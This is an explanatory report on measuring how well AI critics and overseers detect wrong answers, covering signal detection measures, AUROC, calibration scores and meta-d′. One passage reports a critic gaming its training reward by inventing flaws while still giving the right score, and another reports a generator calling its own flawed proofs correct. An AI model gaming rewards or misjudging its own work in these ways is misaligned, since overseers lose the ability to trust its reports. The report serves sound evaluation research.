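# Measuring whether AI critics know when an answer is wrong

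## What a critic's verdicts can and cannot show

An AI critic is a language model that judges whether a given answer is correct. It is also called a verifier, a judge or an overseer. The model that wrote the answer is the generator, and it may be the same model as the critic. People use critics because generators produce work faster than anyone can check it, so the critics' reliability now matters a lot. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. This is a poor measure because a critic can lose accuracy for two different reasons. It may be unable to tell good work from bad, or it may tell them apart well enough but reject too readily. Signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates these two failings.

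Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), for example, tested how well AI critics mark mathematical proofs in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, such as a lemma applied without justification. One problem asks for a proof that, for every large enough odd number n, the digits of nᵏ written in base 2n all exceed a given d. The critic reads the problem and an attempted proof, looks for flaws, and awards 0 to 7 marks. In one version of the test, it also gets a correct solution and a marking scheme. The other version omits both, which makes the judging reference-free.

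Ospanov and colleagues scored the critics by their agreement with expert marks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two experts who marked the same 48 solutions had an agreement of 0.76. The models, which included Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 (a generation or more behind the current ones), scored below 0.70 with the reference solution and at most 0.53 without it. But agreement, like accuracy, depends partly on how strict a critic is. A critic that put all 48 solutions in the right order and then took two marks off most of them would score lower only because it was strict.

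Critics' verdicts have uses beyond grading. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 without a reference solution, and used those scores as the reward for training a generator. For the hardest problems, they also used critiques to select which proofs to revise. The final model wrote 64 candidate proofs, produced 64 separate critiques of each, and kept revising the highest-scoring proofs until one passed all 64 critiques. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies use critics to review other models' work in code review, content moderation and compliance checks.

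### The four outcomes

When the critic's output is reduced to a verdict of accept or reject, there are four possible outcomes, because the answer can be right or wrong. Signal detection theory treats one of those two states as the signal. Here the signal is always a wrong answer, so a hit means the critic rejected a wrong answer.

| | Critic rejects | Critic accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
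| **Answer is right** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right answers that it rejects. These two rates determine the rest of the table, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the rate of correct acceptance is 1 − F.

The test has to include both right and wrong answers. A critic that rejects everything scores 100% on a collection of wrong answers, and that score doesn't show that it would reject right answers too. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls testing only one of the two cases "a surprisingly common mistake" in research on people.

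When a critic gives marks, someone also has to choose the pass mark. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) has GPT-5.4 judge proofs and instructs it to count a solution as correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. If the people who labelled the test proofs used the same threshold, the instruction simply tells the critic what "correct" means. If they counted anything below 7 as wrong, the instruction makes the critic accept some proofs they labelled wrong, and those misses don't show that it failed to notice the errors.

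A hit also doesn't show that the critic found the error. During training, Shao and colleagues' critic could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score while inventing the flaw. They trained a second model to check whether the alleged flaws existed and justified the score, and made its judgement part of the critic's reward. The second model's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of the scores stayed the same, so the verdicts alone would have shown no improvement. Chen and colleagues recorded whether each rejection named the requirement that the answer violated. In their task, which was rather easy, 98% of hits did.

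### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a suspicion score, x, measures how much evidence the critic has that an answer is wrong. Wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones, but the scores overlap because some correct proofs look odd and some incorrect ones read smoothly. The critic rejects an answer whenever x exceeds a threshold, k.

The equal-variance Gaussian model adds two assumptions: the scores of right answers and the scores of wrong answers both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the two curves have the same width. Take that width, the standard deviation, as the unit of measurement, and put the average right answer at zero:

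Right answers: x ~ N(0, 1)

Wrong answers: x ~ N(d′, 1)

The distance between the two averages, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the critic's sensitivity. The hit rate is the part of the wrong-answer curve that lies above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the right-answer curve that lies above it. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, H = Φ(d′ − k) and F = Φ(−k). Let z be the inverse of Φ, the function that turns a proportion back into a number of standard deviations. Then z(H) = d′ − k and z(F) = −k, and two lines of algebra give

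d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] = k − d′/2

The criterion, c, is the distance from the threshold to the point midway between the two curves. It measures the critic's response bias, which is its tendency to accept or reject regardless of the answer. At c = 0 the critic favors neither. If c is negative, the critic rejects on slight evidence, and if c is positive, it requires strong evidence to do so. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same pair of formulas to language models that must decide whether to act.

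Here are two critics. The rates come from Wixted, who uses them for two imaginary people trying to recognise faces.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| d′ | 1.99 | 2.05 |
| c | 0 | −1.03 |
| Accuracy, 50% of answers wrong | 84% | 74% |
| Accuracy, 10% of answers wrong | 84% | 55% |
| Accuracy, 90% of answers wrong | 84% | 93% |

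On balanced data critic A looks ten points better. Yet the two separate wrong answers from right ones almost equally well, with B very slightly ahead. B has simply put its threshold at the average right answer, so it rejects half of all good work. The last two rows show how little accuracy reveals about a critic on its own: the same two critics, with the same habits, change places depending on how many of the answers happen to be wrong. (They draw level when about 71% are.)

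B's strictness isn't necessarily a fault, either. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Critic A accepts 16 of the wrong answers and rejects 144 good ones, while critic B accepts 2 and rejects 450. Someone with candidate solutions to spare might well prefer B, since only 0.4% of what it accepts is wrong, against 2.1% for A. Chen and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as depending on how bad each kind of error is, and on these numbers B is the better choice if a miss is more than about 22 times as bad as a false alarm. For measurement, the difference between a low d′ and a badly placed criterion matters because the first calls for a better critic, while the second may need only a different instruction or cut-off.

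Many papers use the opposite convention. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports two "false positives" in 159 checks of an answer grader, meaning two wrong answers that the grader accepted. Here those count as misses. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) treats the correct answer as the signal. Applied to verdicts, that convention makes accepting a right answer a hit, with rate 1 − F, and accepting a wrong answer a false alarm, with rate 1 − H. The value of d′ is the same under both conventions, but c has the opposite sign. The sign of c can also differ because some authors omit the minus sign from its formula, as *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) warns.

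### The ROC curve and AUROC

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates describes the critic at one threshold. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, from very strict to very lenient, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the critic gives graded scores, its strictness does not have to be changed to draw the curve, because each cut between neighbouring grades acts as a threshold. A critic that awards 0 to 7 marks therefore yields seven points on the curve.

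The area under the curve is the AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Say three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes nine pairs, and the wrong answer scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. Under the equal-variance model the difference between two such scores is normal with mean d′ and variance 2, which gives

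AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

or 0.92 for critic A and 0.93 for critic B.

AUROC doesn't assume normal distributions, but it does need graded scores. If only verdicts are available, the ROC curve is one point joined to the corners by straight lines, and the area under it is (H + 1 − F)/2. That is 0.84 for critic A and 0.74 for critic B. This area equals accuracy on balanced data, so it is still affected by response bias. Another way to remove the threshold is to show the critic one right and one wrong answer side by side and ask which is wrong, provided the critic doesn't favour whichever answer comes first.

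Cacioli points out that AUROC does not show where on the curve a critic operates. Critics A and B have nearly the same AUROC, but one of them rejects half of all correct answers.

### Where the measures strain

Stanislaw and Todorov stress that d′ is free of response bias only if the curves are normal and equally wide, and that bare verdicts can't test either assumption. Results from language models give some reason to doubt that the widths are equal. Cacioli had three small open models answer factual questions, took the probability that each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence, and checked the widths in 42 combinations of model, question set and sampling temperature. The widths were unequal in all 42, with the evidence more spread out for correct answers than for incorrect ones. This result concerns the models' own answers, so it may not carry over to verdicts on someone else's.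 If it does, d′ could change substantially with the critic's threshold. Suppose the suspicion scores of right answers spread twice as widely as those of wrong ones, and the averages lie two of the narrower standard deviations apart. With a strict threshold, the critic could flag 98% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones. With a lenient threshold, it could flag 50% and 16%. The formula gives a d′ of about 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, though the critic's evidence is the same in both.

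Perfect scores also make d′ hard to interpret. A hit rate of 1 or a false-alarm rate of 0 has an infinite z, so researchers adjust the counts. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of wrong answers and to the number of right answers. When a critic makes no mistakes, the corrected d′ depends mostly on the number of answers tested. The grader in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* made no mistakes on 120 wrong or empty answers and 80 right ones. It had the answer key, so it was matching answers rather than judging them without a reference. Its corrected d′ is about 5.1, but would be about 6.6 if it had made no mistakes on ten times as many answers.

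A d′ score depends on both the critic and the set of answers it judges, so critics can be compared safely only when they judge the same answers. Ospanov and colleagues had people plant errors in one set of olympiad solutions and had Claude Opus 4.6 plant them in another. The critics' agreement with the assigned marks averaged 0.07 lower on the set with errors planted by people.

### Calibration

Critics often attach a probability to what they say, and calibration is the agreement between such stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. If a critic says "80% sure" about 50 of its verdicts, and 40 of the 50 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 are right, it is overconfident. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give a formula that sums this up over all the levels of confidence a judge uses:

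C = (1/N) Σ Nⱼ(fⱼ − p̄ⱼ)²

Here fⱼ is a stated confidence, Nⱼ is the number of judgements made with that confidence, p̄ⱼ is the share of those judgements that were right, and N is the total number of judgements. A perfect score is zero.

Calibration is different from the ability to tell one's right judgements from one's wrong ones. Fleming and Lau imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and states 90% confidence in every correct answer and 80% in every error. The confidence separates correct answers from errors perfectly, but it averages 86%, so the calibration is bad (C is about 0.26). An equally skilled person who says "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence is useless for picking out the errors. A rule for translating the stated numbers would fix the first person's calibration, but no such rule could reveal which of the second person's answers are wrong.

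### Three tasks that look alike

Psychologists distinguish type 1 tasks, which are judgements about the world, from type 2 tasks, which are judgements about whether one's own type 1 judgement was right. The two are easy to confuse in language models because in both cases the model seems to be answering the question "is this correct?" Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24, which is 408, and answers 398. It then sees another model's answer, 418, and rejects it.

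| Task | Question to the model | Type | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its own answer | How likely is it that your 398 is right? | 2 | AUROC2, calibration |
| Verdict on another's answer | Is 418 right? | 1 | d′, c, AUROC |
| Confidence in that verdict | How likely is it that your rejection of 418 is right? | 2 | AUROC2, calibration |

AUROC2 is the AUROC of a type 2 task. It is the chance that a model's confidence is higher for a randomly chosen correct response of its own than for a randomly chosen error.

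Studies of a model's confidence in its own answers borrow most directly from psychology. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, for example, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had three models make a simple judgement, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative, and then rate their confidence in it. Scores for these ratings depend heavily on skill at the initial judgement. A model that guesses has no basis for rating its correct guesses above its wrong ones, so its AUROC2 stays at 0.5. Psychologists therefore also compute meta-d′ and the M-ratio, which take that skill into account.

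A critic's verdict on another model's answer is a type 1 judgement, because that answer is part of the world, just as an X-ray is for a radiologist. The distinction is less clear when the critic also generated the answer, and how the verdict is requested then seems to matter. Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when a separate critic easily found flaws.

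A critic's confidence in its verdict is easy to confuse with its suspicion of the answer. A critic that accepts an answer with 95% confidence has a suspicion score of 5%, while one that rejects it with 95% confidence has a suspicion score of 95%. Anyone computing an AUROC therefore has to know which of the two numbers they are using. Even if a critic's suspicion scores separate wrong answers from right ones well, its confidence may give no indication of which verdicts are mistaken.

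Chen and colleagues had models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews and state their confidence from 0 to 100. When Google's gemma-3-27b wrongly rejected a good recommendation, its confidence averaged 75.6, compared with 91.3 when it rightly accepted one. For Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b, the two averages were 94.4 and 94.9. A company that sent low-confidence rejections to a human reviewer would have a fair chance of catching gemma's wrong rejections but almost no chance of catching qwen's.

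## Three answers to what a critic's score should measure

A company choosing between gemma and qwen for Chen and colleagues' restaurant task would want a number for how far to trust each model's confidence. Researchers disagree about what that number should measure. Most evaluations of language models report calibration. Some researchers care only about ranking, or whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Psychologists who study human metacognition usually ask about efficiency, or how much of the evidence behind a decision is also reflected in the confidence rating. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so anyone comparing critics has to choose among them. The measures apply to any response that comes with a confidence level. In this report, that response is usually a critic's verdict, though several of the sources deal with a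 model's confidence in its own answers.

### The case for calibrated probabilities

A calibrated probability can go straight into a cost calculation. Suppose a critic gives an answer probability p of being wrong. Accepting the answer costs p × M on average, where M is the cost of a miss. Rejecting it costs (1 − p) × A, where A is the cost of a false alarm. Rejecting is therefore cheaper whenever

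p > A / (A + M)

Suppose a software firm loses $1,900 when faulty code gets through and $100 when an engineer re-examines code that was fine. The firm should reject code when its probability of being faulty is above 100/2,000, or 5%. If the firm moves to a product where faults cost ten times as much, it can keep the same critic and lower the threshold to about 0.5%. But this only works if the critic's probabilities are right. If the critic gives every piece of code in a batch a 2% chance of being faulty when 10% are faulty, the firm accepts them all at an average cost of $190 each, when rejecting them would have cost $90 each.

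Servajean and Servajean point out that when one possible outcome is catastrophic, even slight uncertainty can justify a different choice. The user then needs to know whether "almost certainly fine" means one error in 50 or one in 5,000, and a critic that only ranks answers correctly doesn't provide that. Probabilities also give critics a common scale when they disagree. Fleming and Lau note that a rating of 4 has no meaning outside the experiment that used it. But anyone can check a stated probability of 0.7 against the share of such cases that turned out right.

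The usual summary in machine learning is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the responses into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right responses, and averages the gaps, with bigger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (N_b/N) |p̄_b − f̄_b|

Here N_b is the number of responses in bin b, f̄_b is their average stated confidence, and p̄_b is the share that were right. This is close to the earlier calibration formula C, but uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones. The result depends somewhat on where the evaluator sets the bin boundaries, because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out.

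An older measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. To see why, suppose a model's evidence supports a chance q that its response is right, and the model states f. Its expected penalty is

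q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model's report doesn't affect the second term, and the first term is zero only when f = q. Other penalties that look just as reasonable lack this property. With the plain difference |f − o|, the expected penalty is q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f, which falls as f rises whenever q is above one half. A model that was 70% sure would do best to state 100%. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, names another proper rule, the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred.

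ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A critic can get a perfect ECE of zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every verdict, even if it has evidence that some verdicts are less likely to be right than others.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) turns this into a test with two imaginary models. Model A always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Model A, like the person who always says "60%", is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers are right. Model B is overconfident, but a user who accepted only its 95% answers would never accept a wrong one.

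| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.074 |
| Uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.074 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |

ECE favours model A, which is the wrong choice for anyone who wants to know which answers to trust. The Brier score favours model B. The last three rows show why, since they are the parts into which the Brier score splits:

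Brier = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty is p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the overall accuracy. It is largest when a model is right half the time. Reliability is the C from before, the squared gap between stated confidence and success rate, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution measures how much the success rate varies from one level of confidence to another:

Resolution = (1/N) Σ Nⱼ(p̄ⱼ − p̄)²

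Model A uses only one level of confidence, so its resolution is zero. Model B's success rate is 100% at one level and 0% at the other, which is as much variation as an accuracy of 80% allows. (The stated numbers don't appear in the formula for resolution at all. Fleming and Lau remark that their imagined person, who says 90% when right and 80% when wrong, could improve her resolution with more widely spaced ratings. By their own formula she couldn't, because her resolution already equals her uncertainty, 0.24, and can't exceed it.)

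The example counts against ECE, but someone who favours calibrated probabilities can use the Brier score instead. That is a fairly good defence, though the Brier score also rewards a model for being right more often. A third model that was right 98% of the time and said "98%" every time would score 0.02, far better than model B, even though its confidence is as uninformative as model A's. This is fine for someone who wants the best total performance, but not for someone who wants to know whether a model can tell its good verdicts from its bad ones. Using resolution alone doesn't quite fix the problem, since an accurate model has little uncertainty to resolve. Fleming and Lau describe how researchers on probability judgement met the same problem and built a normalised index of discrimination to deal with it.

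Calibration also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If a critic has a d′ of 2, evidence at the average for wrong answers is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. The calibrated suspicion is then 88% if half of all answers are wrong, but 45% if only 10% are. If errors are rarer in ordinary use, a critic calibrated on a balanced test set would therefore greatly overestimate the chance that an answer is wrong, unless someone told it the new error rate or corrected its numbers. It would still rank the answers as well as before.

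### The case for ranking

On the ranking view, calibration is easy to fix, because anyone with enough labelled examples can correct the stated numbers afterwards. Many uses need only the order of the scores. In selective answering, for example, a system acts on the verdicts it is most confident in and passes the rest to a person. If the person has time to check 200 of 1,000 verdicts, the system sends the 200 with the lowest confidence, and it doesn't matter whether the cutoff is 97% or 40%.

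AUROC2 measures this ordering. To compute it, an evaluator first picks a level of confidence to count as "high" and finds two rates:

H₂ = share of right responses that came with high confidence

F₂ = share of wrong responses that came with high confidence

Psychologists call these the type 2 hit rate and the type 2 false-alarm rate. The names invite confusion with the hits and false alarms of a critic's verdicts. A critic makes a type 2 hit when it confidently accepts a good answer as well as when it confidently rejects a bad one. Each cut-off for "high" gives one pair of rates, and the pairs together trace the type 2 ROC curve. Suppose a critic rates its confidence from 1 to 4, and its ratings fall like this:

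| Confidence rating | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Wrong verdicts | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Counting only 4 as high gives F₂ = 0.10 and H₂ = 0.50. Counting 3 and 4 gives 0.30 and 0.75, and counting 2, 3 and 4 gives 0.60 and 0.90. The area under the straight lines joining these points, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), is 0.78. This is the AUROC2, with ties between ratings counting half. Only the order of the ratings matters, so 70, 71, 72 and 99 would give the same result. In Cacioli's example, AUROC2 is 0.5 for model A and 1 for model B.

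Simpler measures of the same thing turn out to depend on how freely the judge uses high ratings. Fleming and Lau show this for the correlation between confidence and correctness. A humble person who marks every response "low confidence" leaves nothing to correlate, whatever they privately suspect about their errors. (AUROC2 can't recover a distinction that the person never reports, but it doesn't otherwise penalise a general leaning towards low ratings.)

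Another shortcut, putting H₂ and F₂ into the formula for d′ to get a "type 2 d′", z(H₂) − z(F₂), gives misleading results because the formula assumes two normal curves of equal width, and the evidence behind right and wrong verdicts doesn't have that shape. A judge wrongly rejects a good answer when its suspicion score lands above the threshold, so the scores behind wrong rejections are the cut-off tail of a bell curve. For an unbiased judge with a d′ of 2, type 2 d′ comes out at 1.1, 1.3 or 1.5 depending on whether the judge calls a verdict confident when the evidence is at least 0.5, 1 or 2 standard deviations from the midpoint, even though the evidence is the same in each case. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, varied both the decision threshold and the confidence thresholds across their whole ranges and concluded that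 type 2 d′ is not a sound measure.

A bigger problem for comparing critics is the one already mentioned, that AUROC2 rises with skill at the underlying task. Imagine an ideal observer, a judge whose confidence uses all the evidence behind each decision. With an unbiased criterion and a fine-grained confidence scale, the equal-variance model gives these values:

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC2 of an ideal observer |
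|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All four observers use their evidence perfectly, so their scores differ only because their skill differs. A critic with an AUROC2 of 0.80 may be an ideal observer with a d′ of 2, or it may have a d′ of 3 and lose a lot of evidence between the verdict and the confidence rating.

Response bias also affects AUROC2. A strict critic like critic B has its threshold at the average evidence for right answers. If its confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from that threshold, and its d′ is 2, its AUROC2 on balanced data is 0.75. An unbiased critic with the same d′ has an AUROC2 of 0.80.

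Whether this is a fault depends on how the score is used. A company that wants confident verdicts to be right doesn't need to know whether they are right because the critic judges answers well or because it monitors itself well. It should use AUROC2 or, better, measure accuracy on the share of verdicts it plans to act on. But a researcher can't conclude from a new critic's higher AUROC2 that it is better than an old one at knowing when it is wrong, because it may only be wrong less often.

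### Correcting for skill

Psychologists distinguished the two tasks long before anyone could correct a score on one for performance on the other. In 1959, Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner described two types of ROC curve, one for decisions about a signal and one for confidence in those decisions. In 1984, Thomas Nelson, who studied people's sense of what they know, argued that a measure of this sense should have no built-in relation to how much they remember. Rahnev (2024) says task performance is the nuisance variable that has received the most attention in this field.

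Galvin, Podd, Drga and Whitmore (2003) worked out mathematically what the evidence behind right and wrong decisions should look like, given an observer's d′ and criterion. Those two numbers determine the best type 2 ROC curve the observer could produce. In *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, Maniscalco and Lau (2012) built on this by working in the opposite direction. They used a person's actual confidence ratings to estimate the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce them, which they called meta-d′. Fleming and Lau then defined the terms that most of the field now uses. Bias is a general leaning towards high or low confidence, sensitivity is how well confidence separates right responses from wrong ones, and efficiency is sensitivity relative to skill.

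Meta-d′ is in the same units as d′, so the two can be divided:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings are as good as the evidence behind the decisions allows. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 to mean that 30% of that evidence is lost before the judge gives a rating. The ratio can exceed 1 when the judge learns something after deciding, as when a person immediately notices that they pressed the wrong button.

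### Fitting meta-d′

The model behind meta-d′ is the two-curve picture of sensitivity and criterion with some extra thresholds. It is convenient to put zero at the midpoint between the curves, so that right answers have an average suspicion score of −d′/2 and wrong answers an average of d′/2. The critic rejects when the score x exceeds c. It rejects with high confidence when x also exceeds a higher threshold, u, and accepts with high confidence when x falls below a lower one, l. Among rejections, the type 2 rates are then

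H₂ = [1 − Φ(u − d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d′/2)]

F₂ = [1 − Φ(u + d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c + d′/2)]

The numerator of the first fraction is the share of wrong answers that the critic confidently rejects, and the denominator is the share that it rejects at all. The second fraction does the same for right answers, which the critic should not have rejected. The formulas for acceptances mirror these two. As u varies with d′ and c fixed, the pair of rates traces a curve. Curves for different values of d′ don't cross, so a single observed pair identifies one curve, and that curve's d′ is meta-d′.

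Real data have several levels of confidence and some noise, so no single curve passes through every point. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the full procedure. Applied to a critic, it runs as follows:

1. Compute d′ and c from the verdicts alone, leaving the confidence ratings aside.
2. Sort the ratings into four piles, for right rejections, wrong rejections, right acceptances and wrong acceptances, and count how often each rating occurs in each pile.
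3. Choose a trial value of meta-d′ and put the model's criterion at meta-d′ × c/d′.
4. Choose trial confidence thresholds on both sides of the criterion (a four-point scale needs three on each side), and use the areas under the curves to compute the probability of each rating in each pile.
5. Measure how well these probabilities fit the data by the log-likelihood, Σ n log P, where n is the number of times a rating occurred in a pile and P is its predicted probability.
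6. Have an optimisation program adjust the trial values, keeping the thresholds in order, until the log-likelihood is as high as it can get.

The third step is meant to give the ideal observer the same response bias as the real critic, but "the same bias" can mean several things once d′ changes. Maniscalco and Lau take the case of d′ = 3 and c = 1, where the critic rejects 69% of wrong answers. If meta-d′ is 1 and the criterion stays at 1, the ideal observer rejects only 31% of them, because the criterion now lies beyond the average wrong answer. Keeping c/d′ constant moves the criterion to one third, which is a similar position relative to the averages for right and wrong answers, and the observer rejects 57%.

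Suppose an ideal observer has c = 0 and reports high confidence whenever x is more than 1 away from zero. With a d′ of 2, wrong answers have an average x of 1, so the observer confidently rejects half of them. It rejects 84.1% of wrong answers overall, so H₂ = 0.5/0.841 = 0.594. It rejects 15.9% of right answers and confidently rejects 2.3%, so F₂ = 0.023/0.159 = 0.143. Acceptances give the same figures by symmetry. With a d′ of 1, the same thresholds give different values of H₂ and F₂, and the fit detects this difference.

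| Ideal observer | H₂ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2 | 0.594 | 0.143 |
| d′ = 1 | 0.446 | 0.217 |

Suppose a critic's verdicts have a d′ of 2, but its confidence ratings show the second pattern, which we would expect from a critic with a d′ of 1. Its meta-d′ is then 1, and its M-ratio is 0.5.

Greater reluctance to claim high confidence can't fully explain the critic's results. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 could raise its confidence thresholds until H₂ fell to 0.446, but F₂ would then fall to about 0.06. In 1,000 verdicts, of which 841 are right, this observer would be confident in about 375 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones. The critic is confident in about 375 right verdicts and 34 wrong ones, which is 24 more errors than the observer would make with high confidence.

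Maniscalco and Lau tried the method on simulated data in which they knew the cause of the loss. Their simulated observer had a d′ of 2 and made its decisions as usual, but they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the evidence before it rated its confidence on a four-point scale. After 10 million trials, the fitted meta-d′ was 1.07. This is lower than the d′ of the noisy evidence itself, which would give an observer who used it to make decisions a d′ of 2/√2, or 1.41. Maniscalco and Lau therefore call meta-d′ descriptive rather than explanatory. It expresses the quality of the ratings in units of d′, and different mechanisms could produce the same value.

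Unlike AUROC2, the procedure treats acceptances and rejections separately and lets their confidence thresholds differ. In another of Maniscalco and Lau's cases, an observer with a d′ of 2 reports high confidence sparingly for one response and freely for the other, with thresholds at −1.5 and 0.76 instead of −1 and 1. Pooled over both responses, F₂ is still 0.14 but H₂ drops from 0.59 to 0.54, so the pooled curve looks worse although the evidence is unchanged. Meta-d′ stays at 2 because it treats the mismatch as a difference in where the thresholds lie. Maniscalco and Lau concede that one could reasonably count the mismatch as poor metacognition. If a critic's "90% sure" means one thing when it accepts an answer and another when it rejects one, a user who pools the two would certainly notice the difference.

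The best argument for M-ratio is that it helps show whether a critic's confidence ratings are poor because its judgement is poor or because the ratings don't reflect the evidence it used. If a critic's M-ratio is 0.5, the evidence behind its verdicts could support much better confidence ratings, and it might help to ask for the ratings differently or read them from the model's internal probabilities. If its M-ratio is 1, its judgement has to improve for its confidence ratings to improve. Neither AUROC2 nor the Brier score can distinguish these two cases.

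M-ratio is a poor guide to which critic to use, though. Maniscalco and Lau compare two observers who both have a meta-d′ of 1, but the first has a d′ of 1 and the second a d′ of 2, so their M-ratios are 1 and 0.5. By the meta-d′ standard, their ratings discriminate equally well between right and wrong responses. The second observer is right more often, so it would be odd to prefer the first for its higher M-ratio. The ratio also has known statistical faults, such as some remaining dependence on skill and instability in extreme cases. It requires a choice between two responses, so it can be applied to a critic's verdicts but not to freely written answers.

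### Measures that assume less

We can avoid the fitting by dividing the observed AUROC2 by the AUROC2 that an ideal observer with the same d′ and criterion would have. This builds on Maniscalco and Lau's suggestion to compare the observed type 2 curve with the best possible one. In the example above, with only two levels of confidence, the observed area is 0.61 and the expected area is 0.73, so the ratio is 0.85. This looks much better than an M-ratio of 0.5, mainly because even ratings that are pure noise give an AUROC2 of 0.5, and so a ratio of 0.69. Subtracting 0.5 from both areas before dividing gives 0.51. The method still depends partly on the model, because calculating the expected area, unlike the observed one, requires assuming bell curves.

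Dayan's metacognitive information drops the curves altogether. It measures how much a confidence rating reduces one's uncertainty about whether the response was right. Uncertainty here is entropy in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin. For a response that is right with probability p, it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Metacognitive information is the entropy before seeing the confidence rating, minus the average entropy that remains afterwards:

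meta-I = h(P(right)) − Σ P(confidence) × h(P(right | confidence))

Dayan works this out for a person who judged the tilt of a faint striped pattern 998 times and was right 855 times. That accuracy leaves an entropy of 0.593 bits. The person was highly confident 420 times and right in 415 of them, which leaves 0.093 bits. In the other 578 trials they were right 440 times, which leaves 0.793 bits. Weighting these two by how often they occurred and subtracting gives

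0.593 − (420/998) × 0.093 − (578/998) × 0.793 ≈ 0.094 bits

So the confidence rating removed about 16% of the uncertainty over whether the person was right.

This measure doesn't assume normal distributions or require a two-way decision, so it works for freely written answers as well as for verdicts. Finer ratings can also raise the score. A judge who can reliably tell an 82% case from an 88% case gives more information than one who calls both "85%", and Dayan argues that M-ratio doesn't reflect this difference. But the measure ignores what the labels mean. A critic that said "certain" when it was wrong and "guessing" when it was right would get full marks, because a user who knew about the reversal could exploit it. AUROC2 would show the reversal by falling below 0.5.

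Raw metacognitive information still depends on skill, and Dayan offers two ways to correct for this. The first divides the raw information by what an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide. Of the two, this correction is more similar to M-ratio, but the numbers aren't interchangeable. In the worked example, the ideal observer's high and low ratings carry 0.085 bits and the critic's carry 0.022, so the critic provides about a quarter of the possible information, whereas its M-ratio was one half. Whether a critic "uses half of its evidence" therefore depends on the unit used to measure evidence.

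Dayan's other correction divides by the total uncertainty about whether the response is right, as in the 16% above. It doesn't require d′, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of skill. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time, which leaves 0.89 bits of uncertainty. Its confidence removes only 0.052 of those bits, or about 6%, even though it makes the best possible use of its evidence.

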